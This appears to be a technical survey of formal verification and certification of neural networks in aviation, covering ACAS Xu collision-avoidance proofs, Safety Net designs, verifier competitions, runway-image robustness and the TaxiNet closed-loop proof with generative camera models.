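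The safety guarantee depended on the aircraft turning at almost exactly the advised rates. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed even slight deviations, the analysis could reach a near midair collision. They then trained networks that alert more often, and could prove these safe with a turn-rate error of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when position measurements could be off by 5%. With those measurement errors, many cells of the state space allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. None of this shows that the networks would really fail, because the analysis overestimates where the aircraft can go and can include collisions that could never happen.

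The backward search is much better at finding real failures. Bak and Tran ran it on the larger ACAS Xu networks with the same two fixed speeds and proved the rounded system safe in about a minute, or at most about two hours of total processor time. Their proof took far less computation than Julian and Kochenderfer's, but it applies to a modified system, while the older proof covers the networks as they are. A certification authority would probably find the older proof easier to use if it covered more than one pair of speeds.

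VerticalCAS tolerated imprecise flying better, and its proof still held with errors of up to 5 ft/s² in the ownship's acceleration. But if the pilot took three seconds to respond, the network could keep reversing its advice, and the analysis found many possible near midair collisions (NMACs). A rule blocking a second reversal solved the problem.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to get a closed-loop guarantee from an open-loop check. The method uses a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are safe in each situation. For a car following another, the envelope might always permit braking, but permit acceleration only if the gap is large enough. A proof about the vehicles' motion, done once, shows that a vehicle that stays inside the envelope will never collide. A verifier then only has to show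 that the network always chooses an action that the envelope permits. Unlike the ten ACAS Xu properties, this open-loop property is strong enough to rule out collisions.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with 270 units each, larger than the ones Julian and Kochenderfer had analysed, for intruders in level flight. The networks depend on the previous advisory, and the check covered eight of these. After "do not climb" and "do not descend", the verifier proved that no later advisory would lead to a collision, though the proof excluded "clear of conflict". It found unsafe advisories after each of the other six. In one example, the system has advised a climb, then switches to advising a descent, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, the verifier found failures even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

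The tool also lists all the regions of the input space where a network breaks the rule. There are between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions for each of the six unsafe cases. Designers could use this list to retrain the networks or to decide where a backup controller should take over.

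## Can a compressed ACAS Xu be made certifiable?

The networks in which Bak and Tran found collisions were meant to reproduce a table. Engineers can therefore use the table as the specification, find every state where a network's answer differs from the table's, and store the table's answer for those states. This design, called a Safety Net, needs no list of properties like the ten in *Reluplex*, because the table gives a right answer for every state it lists.

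### How a Safety Net works

Networks hold most of the table in compressed form, and a small extract of the table covers the states where their advisory differs from the table's. In flight, a piece of conventional code called the check module looks up the current state in the extract and runs a network only if the state isn't there.

Suppose the table lists "weak left" for some state and the network outputs "clear of conflict". Engineers find the disagreement on the ground and add the table's entry to the extract, so the aircraft turns left in that state. They don't have to retrain the network or find out why it was wrong, and a less accurate network only makes the extract larger.

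Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, introduced the design for the horizontal advisories. They wanted a guarantee that also covered the states between the table's entries, so they divided the input space into boxes with listed states at the corners. All speeds together would give about 36.8 million boxes. The team fixed the ownship's speed at 438 ft per second and the intruder's at 414, and assumed that vertical separation was already lost. This left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions: distance, direction and heading. In each box, the network had to satisfy

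advisories the network can give ⊆ advisories the table can give.

If all eight corners of a box list "weak left", the network must advise "weak left" everywhere inside it. If the corners differ, the network may give any advisory the table allows in that box.

The team first ran DeepPoly, an abstract interpretation tool, which took about 15 minutes per network design. DeepPoly overestimates the range of each output, so it can prove that a box is correct but not that it is wrong. The team then ran the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet on the undecided boxes for 48 to 63 hours per design, and added the boxes that still failed to the extract.

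The team's two selected designs agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of the listed states. These averages are less impressive than they look, because a program that never advised a turn would do about as well beyond 10,000 ft, where about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict". Below 5,000 ft only 15% are "clear of conflict", and the networks agreed with the table less often at short range.

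The box proofs are much stronger evidence. If one advisory has the best score at every corner of a box, it also has the best interpolated score everywhere inside. About 87% of the boxes have a single advisory, and a proof for one of these boxes shows that the network matches the table at every point in it.

The guarantee is weaker in the other 13%. A network could output "clear of conflict" at a corner where the table lists "weak left" and still pass, if the table lists "clear of conflict" elsewhere in the box. Damour and colleagues claim a formal guarantee that the outputs will exactly match the table's, which is more than this condition establishes.

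They also say the speeds they fixed are the worst case most of the time, because the table's decisions are similar when an aircraft flies slower. But many of the collisions that Bak and Tran later found involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Covering all speeds would take 121 times as many boxes. If each group of 304,000 boxes took 48 hours, the check would take about eight months on the same equipment, although engineers could divide the work among many computers.

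### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Damour and colleagues wrote one with 120 elements for the whole subsystem, based on the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems. It includes defeaters, which are reasons why a conclusion might be false, such as that matching a standardized table may not be enough to validate a network whose inner workings nobody can trace. The team responded to this defeater by simulating encounters and comparing how the two systems behaved.

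Several of the same engineers developed the argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022), which presents reusable patterns for meeting the objectives of the standard now called ED-324 and applies them to ACAS Xu. According to Christensen and colleagues, the case depends on the table being the formal specification, so checking that the system matches the table exactly amounts to checking it against its requirements in every case. The Safety Net corrects any mismatch that remains.

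The argument is easy to follow and challenge. It fails if the table is a poor specification or the comparison omits states the aircraft can encounter. It also depends on the check module, but that is ordinary code that engineers can develop under DO-178C.

Gabreau and colleagues call their paper a free interpretation of a draft, and they expected to revise parts of the argument. Christensen and colleagues think a wrong advisory could be catastrophic. If a hazard analysis confirmed this, the function would fall outside the draft, which covers functions only up to Level C.

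### Every grid point instead of every region

In a 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center replaced the box proofs with an exhaustive check of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the open-source imitations for which Julian and Kochenderfer had produced closed-loop proofs. They ran each network on every state in its table and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong.

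To keep the extracts small, they compared different types of unit, depths and widths, and trained each network five times. ReLU units worked best. The final networks have three layers of 100 units for HorizontalCAS and five for VerticalCAS. These networks learn only which advisory is best, not its score.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystems | 40 | 9 |
| States per subsystem | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
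| States that the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the extracts | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Testing every case on a finite grid establishes as much as a proof. At the reported workstation speeds, a full check would take 43 seconds for HorizontalCAS (about 20 microseconds per state) and 28 minutes for VerticalCAS (about 46 microseconds per state). Engineers should repeat the check on the aircraft's computer, where slightly different arithmetic could change which of two close outputs is higher.

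Christensen and colleagues argue that the check meets several of EASA's learning assurance objectives by construction. LM-04 requires a limit on how much worse the network may perform in service than in development, and they set it at zero because the comparison covers every listed state. They consider that the same check verifies the network against its requirements both after training (LM-10) and after implementation (IMP-11). They also consider the stability and robustness objectives to be met as a by-product.

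The argument about LM-04 and LM-10 is convincing for the listed states. But a real encounter almost always falls between listed states, so the system rounds to the nearest grid point before using the extract or a network. HorizontalCAS lists directions 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 40,000 ft away, that is a sideways shift of about 3,100 ft, six times the horizontal limit for an NMAC.

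A tiny change in the measured direction can also move the state across a rounding boundary and change the advisory. Comparing the network with the table cannot show whether this is acceptable, because both receive the same rounded input. Agreement at the grid points therefore probably cannot establish stability or robustness in EASA's sense, which concerns such small changes.

Sources disagree about what the original system does between grid points. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes ACAS X as interpolating the scores of neighbouring entries, while *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAS Xu as using the nearest entry. Christensen and colleagues say their rounding deliberately deviates from the original tables, and they leave continuous coverage to future work.

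Rounding can still be a reasonable design choice. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed rounding to verify ACAS Xu networks by running them on every possible input, and found the loss of accuracy acceptable. Bak and Tran's backward search could show whether a rounded system allows collisions. The new Safety Nets would need their own search, because Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs apply to different networks that receive exact values.

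### Does the network save any memory?

After rounding, the networks only ever receive inputs for which engineers have already listed the right answers. The obvious alternative is to store that list. One byte is enough for an advisory, and a program can calculate where each state's entry is, so the list does not need to include the states themselves:

HorizontalCAS: 40 × 53,792 bytes ≈ 2.1 MiB

VerticalCAS: 9 × 4,053,465 bytes ≈ 34.8 MiB.

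The plain lists take less than half the space of one Safety Net and less than a sixth of the other. For HorizontalCAS, the networks take more space than the complete list of answers even without the extract.

The extracts are large because each exception has to identify the state it belongs to. In VerticalCAS, an exception takes about 280 bytes. The networks are wrong on 2.23% of states, so each exception would have to take less than about 45 bytes (1/0.0223) for the extracts to be smaller than a plain list with one byte per state. Christensen and colleagues propose an encoding with 17 bytes per exception, which they estimate would reduce the VerticalCAS total to 20 MiB. Their figures suggest about 15 MiB. But there are only nine possible advisories, so the plain list needs only four bits per state, which would reduce it to 17.4 MiB. The networks would then save almost no space, and for HorizontalCAS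 they would still make the system larger.

The study compares its Safety Nets with a table of at least 4 GiB and reports two size reductions, one of almost three orders of magnitude and the other of slightly more than one. The comparison is misleading because the table is for the real ACAS Xu, while the networks reproduce much simpler systems. HorizontalCAS, for example, has a single speed for each aircraft. Christensen and colleagues do warn that the networks' sizes do not represent a production system. At this scale, saving memory does not justify using a network.

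The full system is larger. According to Boniol and colleagues, its horizontal logic has five tables, one for each previous advisory, and each table has nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 megabytes. Storing each advisory as one byte would take about 449 megabytes in total, leaving little room on a flight computer with 512 megabytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid as fine as theirs, covering all the speeds and distances in the standard, would have about 1.2 billion states in each subsystem. Compression would be worthwhile in both cases, but it does not require a neural network.

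Boniol and colleagues stored the advisories from all five full tables in a total of about 12 megabytes, without changing any of them. They used binary decision diagrams, which turn a table into a sequence of yes-or-no questions and merge parts that lead to the same answers. For the ground spoilers, the first question might be whether the system is armed. If it is not, the spoilers stay down whatever the other inputs are, so this one answer covers four of the eight combinations. The ACAS Xu tables compress well because large regions share one advisory. The team generated about 1.5 million lines of C from the diagrams and checked the program against every table entry.

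In the same paper, five of the public ACAS Xu networks gave the table's advisory in 92–99% of the states where it was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of the states that called for a turn. Boniol and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of approximating narrow regions. Some of the disagreement may instead arise because the designers trained these networks on an earlier table with 120 million states in total, about a quarter as many as the five tables have.

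### The missing scores

The diagrams omit the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders or when the sensors leave several states possible. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the table and a network give these scores:

| | Table: left | Table: right | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | −1 | −3 | −1 | −6 |
| Second state | −6 | −2 | −6 | −2 |
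| Average | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4 |

The network and the table give the same best advisory in each state, so the network would pass the checks behind a Safety Net. But when the system averages the scores, the table's scores lead to a right turn and the network's to a left turn.

Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which does not store the scores, supports only a single intruder. Storing them would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The 2026 Safety Nets also drop the scores. The networks in the 2021 study were trained to estimate them, but the proofs cover only the resulting advisories. None of these guarantees covers the scores, even though they account for most of the full table's size and are therefore the best reason to compress it.

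### Whether the table is right

Pagetti (2022), a co-author of both French papers, calls ACAS Xu the simplest case for certifying machine learning because the right answer is known. The table is the reference for the network, but the table itself can give an advisory that leads to a collision.

Boniol and colleagues checked the ten *Reluplex* properties on the full tables. Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 held after every previous advisory, while 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed after some of them. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the properties should count as the truth, but some of these failures may not show a conflict between the two. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the researchers must have checked modified versions. *Reluplex* had tested property 5 on only one of the 45 networks, and a failure after a different previous advisory would not contradict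 that result. Property 8, which a network had violated, held on the table. This supports the *Reluplex* team's decision to treat the violation as a fault in the network.

A more demanding test compares the table with the physics of the encounter. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) did this for the vertical advisories of ACAS X in FAA-sponsored research. They worked out the positions and speeds from which an advisory prevents an NMAC, and proved the result with a theorem prover. They assumed that the aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed and that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant. For advisories such as "do not climb", they also assumed that the pilot responds within five seconds and that the ownship then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s².

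Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same altitude and close at 1,000 ft per second. The system advises a climb at 25 ft per second, and the ownship responds as before. After the five-second delay, it takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and gains 39 ft. It climbs the remaining 61 ft in another 2.4 seconds, so it is 100 ft above the intruder about 10.6 seconds after the advisory. The intruder must still be at least 500 ft away then, so the advisory is safe only if the system issues it when the intruder is at least about 11,050 ft away.

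If *L* stands for the condition that an advisory is safe in this sense, the theorem has the form

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this notation to restate the original result. At each step, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test *L* or keeps the old one, and the aircraft then accelerate and move. The asterisk allows any number of steps, and the square brackets mean the conclusion holds after every possible run. If the encounter starts in a safe configuration, the aircraft never collide.

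One version of *L* requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future time. An explicit version turns this into a formula that a program can evaluate from the current positions and speeds, which makes it practical to compare the regions with the table. Proving the table safe directly would have been infeasible because there are 29,212,664 regions between the table's entries and at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

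Jeannin and colleagues found states in which the table's advisory was outside the safe region. An aircraft that followed the advisory as modelled could still have a near mid-air collision (NMAC). A later advisory might prevent it, so the longer version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), also accounts for later advisories. It still reports conflicts between the theorem and the table.

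The proofs took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to generate the explicit formulas automatically. The first models did not let the intruder manoeuvre, but the 2021 work adds both vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. The proofs cover only vertical advisories, so they cannot show whether ACAS Xu's horizontal tables are safe.

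### Collisions against needless alerts

The designers reply that they built the table to balance collisions against disruptive alerts, not to eliminate every collision. With the earlier example's penalties of 1,000 for an NMAC and 1 for an advisory, the system stays silent if the risk is below one in a thousand, even if an advisory would remove it completely. It also stays silent if an NMAC is certain either way, because an advisory would raise the total penalty from 1,000 to 1,001. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* shows a region of this general kind in a simplified example, where the best action is to give no advisory although a collision is imminent.

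*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) says ACAS X cannot eliminate the risk of a near mid-air collision, partly because of sensor noise, slow pilot responses and the need to keep the alert rate acceptable. On one set of encounters, ACAS X gave 121,267 alerts, compared with 252,656 for the older TCAS, and also reduced the overall collision risk as measured by near mid-air collisions. Fewer needless alerts could make pilots more willing to follow the necessary ones, but a proof about a single encounter does not account for this benefit.

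This reply is reasonable where the table gives no advisory or gives one late. It is less convincing where the table advises one manoeuvre when another would have been safe, because the system has already alerted the pilot and the better advisory might be no more disruptive. Each such case needs its own explanation, and engineers can use the proved regions to find these cases. *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, goes further and presents a controller that chooses only actions proved safe under the model's assumptions. Such a controller would still have to keep its alert rate acceptable.

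The evidence prepared for authorities reflects the designers' view. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, which covers a change to the version for crewed aircraft, compares ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. That is more than six times the 4.6 billion failure-free hours that the zero-failure rule requires to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours. However, the comparison measures average performance in modelled traffic, and the system does not have to avoid an NMAC in every encounter.

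A Safety Net copies the table's choices, good or bad. In simulation, the first ACAS Xu network avoided an NMAC by turning early. A Safety Net would undo that turn because it would count as an error when checked against the table.

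## What can be proved about a network that reads images?

A Safety Net works because engineers can list every state and look up the right advisory for it. No such list exists for camera images, nor does a table of the right answer for every possible image. A two-megapixel colour image consists of about six million numbers, whereas an ACAS Xu network has five inputs.

Networks that read images are hard to verify both because they have so many inputs and because the relevant images are hard to define. An engineer can define "an intruder close ahead" with a few limits on distance and angle, and a verifier can search everything inside those limits. Nobody knows how to write such limits for "an image that shows a runway". As Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, this would mean defining every array of pixels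 that looks like a runway. Most possible arrays look like static, and a network's response to them hardly matters.

Researchers have therefore proved narrower statements, either about all images close to a given photograph or about all images that a model of the camera can produce.

### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an image *x*₀ if its answer stays the same for every image within a set distance of *x*₀. Suppose the network gives each class a score *f* and chooses the class with the highest score, which for *x*₀ is class *c*. Local robustness then means that

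f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j and every x with max |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε.

The maximum covers all the inputs *i*, so every input may change by up to ε at the same time. Brightness usually has 255 steps, so ε = 2/255 lets each value move up or down by up to two steps. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so this ε allows up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, different images.

Adding random noise to test images reveals little about the worst-case change, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. If a network multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, random changes of up to 2/255 per input typically shift the total by about 0.0025. If every input changes by the full 2/255 in the direction that increases the total, the total shifts by 0.24. A proof of local robustness has to cover such worst-case changes too.

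The proof does not establish that the network's answer at *x*₀ is correct. If a network mistakes a taxiway for a runway in one image, a verifier may be able to prove that the network makes the same mistake for every nearby image. In service, almost every image will also be farther than ε from any image that engineers have checked.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of the changes that occur in flight. If a slight camera tilt shifts the picture by one pixel, a pixel that showed dark asphalt may now show a white runway marking. Its value changes by far more than 2/255, so the proof does not cover the shift, even though a pilot would hardly notice it.

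### The reach of current verifiers

Researchers compare verification tools in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that still uses the ten ACAS Xu properties. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, eight teams entered, and the questions came from 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones.

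The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both years. It calculates linear bounds on the output of each layer and splits the problem into cases if the bounds are too loose. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it answered 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

This success rate of 94% does not mean that engineers could verify 94% of real networks. People propose questions that current tools have some chance of answering in the time allowed, and 1,080 of them concern small text classifiers with only 30 inputs. The image benchmarks vary widely in size:

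| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for comparison | 5 | 13,000 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 |
| Collins Aerospace (extended track) | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 6 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is far larger than the vision transformers, but some of the VGGNet-16 questions let only one pixel vary, so those proofs leave out most of the network's behaviour. The vision transformers are small, but their proposers had to make them shallow and narrow because attention layers are hard to verify.

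Certified accuracy is a better measure of what a proof can deliver. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. One group of competition networks was trained with methods designed to make proofs easier. The group's proposer ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

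| Images and permitted change | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Even in the best of these cases, a third of the images have no proof. Making the networks provable also lowers their accuracy, since ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Widening the first network raised its accuracy to 85.4%, but lowered its certified accuracy to 60.3% and more than doubled the share of undecided images.

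Errors in the tools are another concern for anyone who wants credit under DO-333. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An early prototype failed in one of these ways 955 times, the fourth-place tool 94 times, and the winner once. An applicant who used the winner would still have to explain that failure.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Still, a good competition score would not replace the evidence that tool qualification requires. The organizers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as the model checker Kind 2 does.

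### Runway images, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels

Research on runway detection often uses LARD, a public set of images of landing approaches. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses it to study robustness to changes in camera viewpoint, which suits flight better than robustness to independent changes in each pixel. A homography maps one view of a flat surface to the view from another camera position. A runway is nearly flat, so a range of homographies can describe how its image changes when the camera moves or tilts.

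The competition has no benchmark for runway visibility, so the researchers trained their own classifier. They shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels to suit current verifiers. At that resolution, if the camera has a 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 metres wide is less than one pixel wide until the aircraft is about 1,250 metres away. A landing system would need to locate the runway much earlier.

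The researchers also made the task easier. The classifier decides only whether a runway is present, not where it is. An image counts as positive if the runway covers more than 25 pixels and as negative if it covers less than one, and they discarded the images in between. These probably include many distant runways, which are the hard cases.

The verification questions used only images that the classifier already gets right. This is sensible for comparing verification methods, but the resulting success rate does not apply to all images. If a classifier were right on 95% of images and a verifier proved it robust on 80% of those, the proofs would cover 76% of the whole set.

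Other researchers have tried the harder task of locating the runway. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes work by Kouvaros and colleagues, who verified the robustness of networks that find key points in an image, which a system can use to calculate the aircraft's position. According to the same survey, studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describe their operational design domain in detail. Without that description, an authority cannot judge which conditions the verified images represent.

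Engineers who need assurance for such a network often fall back on evaluating it with held-out data, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The paper proposes also examining the features that a runway network computes internally, but states that fully explaining a large network's decisions is not yet possible.

### TaxiNet and a model of the camera

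Local robustness concerns one image at a time, but safety depends on where the aircraft goes. Katz and colleagues obtained a closed-loop guarantee for TaxiNet, a research network that uses images from a camera on the right wing to keep a Cessna 208B on a runway while it taxis at 5 metres per second. They wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that it moves towards the centre.

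From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft that is 5 metres to one side and pointing straight along the runway should therefore steer 3.7 degrees back towards the centre. TaxiNet receives pixels, so engineers analysing it need some description of which images the camera can produce from each position. If it received *p* and θ directly, they could analyse it much like ACAS Xu.

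Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second network, called a generator, which turns a position, a heading and two extra numbers into an image. The extra numbers stand for differences between images taken at the same *p* and θ, such as whether the camera sees a painted dash or the gap after it. Joining the two networks gives

(p, θ, z₁, z₂) → generator → image → TaxiNet → steering angle.

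The joined network has four inputs, few enough for existing verifiers.

The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a competing network learned to tell generated images from the simulator's. They also had to simplify the problem. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that they reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 × 16, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. They then trained a smaller generator to imitate the first, because the verifier could not easily handle the original.

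For the proof, they divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles over all positions and headings in the cell and all permitted values of *z*₁ and *z*₂. Suppose an aircraft is 5 metres from the centre line with no heading error, and TaxiNet's estimate could be anything from 4 to 6 metres, depending on the image. The steering angle then lies between about 3.0 and 4.4 degrees, and the analysis marks every cell that the aircraft could reach with any angle in that range. It repeats this step by step, as in the proofs for HorizontalCAS.

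The result covers most starting positions on the runway, whose edges are 10 metres either side of the centre line. If the heading error is reasonably small, the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway. The analysis is inconclusive for aircraft near an edge and pointing outwards, which probably do not have room to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stays there.

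### How much the guarantee depends on the generator

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues think the generator is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so strictly speaking the guarantee may not cover even the 10,000 images used to train the generator.

They therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one, on a scale where turning a single black pixel white counts as 1. For the generator they chose, the worst mismatch was a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line. Another generator had apparently learned to draw only the gaps between the centre-line dashes. A proof based on that generator would not have covered images that show a dash, and the verifier's output would not have revealed the omission.

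Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of *z*₁ and *z*₂ from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the extremes. This hardly affected their distance measure, but a modelling choice like this can decide what a proof covers. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

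A stronger proof would show that the steering stays safe for every image within some distance of a generated one. The distance could be large enough to include all the training images. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of variation in this way, but the verifier would again have to handle all 128 pixels.

Newer models of the camera are more accurate and easier to interpret. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. Each condition has a stated range, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. For the taxiing aircraft, the new model had almost the same number of parameters as the small GAN generator, but its typical pixel error was about a fifth lower.

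Akinwande and colleagues then ran proofs on a different problem, a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The car's camera images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the researchers divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Camera model | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 GPU-hours |
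| Grey images, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour images, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

An older GAN generator produced the grey images, and the new model produced the colour images. Almost all of the undecided colour cells were ones the tool had not yet analysed. Most of the failures were probably unavoidable, because even full braking from the start, at the stated maximum deceleration, would be too late in about 31% of possible situations.

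The experiment also showed that a more accurate network can be harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues compared versions of the part that estimates distance from the image. A large attention-based version had an average error of 0.17 metres, and a smaller conventional one had an average error of 0.38 metres. In about ten GPU-hours, the tool proved only 10 cells safe with the large version, compared with 120 with the smaller one. A designer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

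Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either model to a real camera. All their images came from simulators, and the only evidence that the new model is faithful comes from a test that compared it with images not used in training.

### The EASA and Daedalean studies

EASA explored a mainly statistical approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based flight systems. Their first study, CoDANN, ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used landing guidance as its example. It introduced the W-shaped process that EASA later adopted for learning assurance. The second study ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and examined a network that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of both.

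The studies treat the right answer as a function *f* that nobody can easily program. For landing guidance, *f* might turn an image into the positions of the runway's corners. Engineers know its value only for the images they have labelled, and even there only up to a small labelling error δ:

data = pairs (x, f(x) + δ).

Training produces an approximation of *f*, and the developers measure its error on a separate test set. They might count an image as a failure if any estimated corner is more than a few pixels from the labelled one. Like any test-set bound, the result holds for new images only if the test images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images seen in service. According to Cima and colleagues, any guarantee on unseen data requires a check that inputs fit this distribution.

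The FAA also worked with Daedalean on a study, published in 2022, of a network that uses a camera to guide small aircraft to a runway. The study examined whether the W-shaped process could serve the FAA's purposes as well.

Video from an aircraft easily breaks both conditions. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, NASA researcher Brat describes how his team kept near-identical images from inflating the measured accuracy. They assigned whole blocks of video to training or testing and discarded the images at the edges of each test block.

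This makes the test set more independent of the training set, but the images seen in service may still differ from both. Brat expects that they often will in tasks such as runway identification. His team therefore built a series of test sets that differ more and more from the training data, to find how far conditions can drift before performance drops. The results can help set the limits of the operational design domain, but they do not give a bound on the failure rate.

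### From one image to one landing

CoDANN examined how guarantees for a network, together with filtering, could be used in the safety assessment of a whole landing system. Filtering combines successive images so that one bad estimate does not immediately misdirect the aircraft. How much it helps depends on whether errors occur one at a time or in clusters.

Suppose the network fails on one image in 1,000, an approach consists of 3,000 images taken over five minutes, and the filter copes with anything short of ten bad images in a row. If *q* is the failure rate per image and *r* the chance that a bad image is followed by another, the expected number of such runs in a landing of *N* images is about

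N × q × (1 − r) × r⁹.

The factor *q*(1 − *r*) is the rate at which runs of bad images begin, and *r*⁹ is the chance that a run lasts at least ten images.

| Chance that the next image is also bad | Landings with ten bad images in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 3 in 10²⁷ |
| 50% | 1 in 340 |
| 90% | 1 in 9 |
| 100% (a whole approach is good or bad) | 1 in 1,000 |

The error rate per image is the same in every row. The system would almost never fail if errors were independent, but moderate clustering would make it useless. Errors can be expected to cluster, because the wet surface or low sun that spoils one image is still there a tenth of a second later.

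Engineers can estimate *r* from recorded approaches, but the chain in this example is a simplification. It is safer to count each approach as one trial, as in the earlier test-set calculation, and measure how often the filtered output goes wrong.

The TaxiNet proof allows *z*₁ and *z*₂ to take any permitted values at every step, so the guarantee holds for every sequence of generated images, even when the images are strongly correlated and errors cluster.

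*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to enlarge the box that a network draws around a runway. For each of *n* labelled images, engineers calculate the margin the box needed to contain the whole runway. They sort these margins from smallest to largest and use the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up, where *a* is the error rate they accept. With 999 images and *a* = 0.01, they use the 990th margin, and a box enlarged by it has at least a 99% probability of containing the whole runway in a new image.

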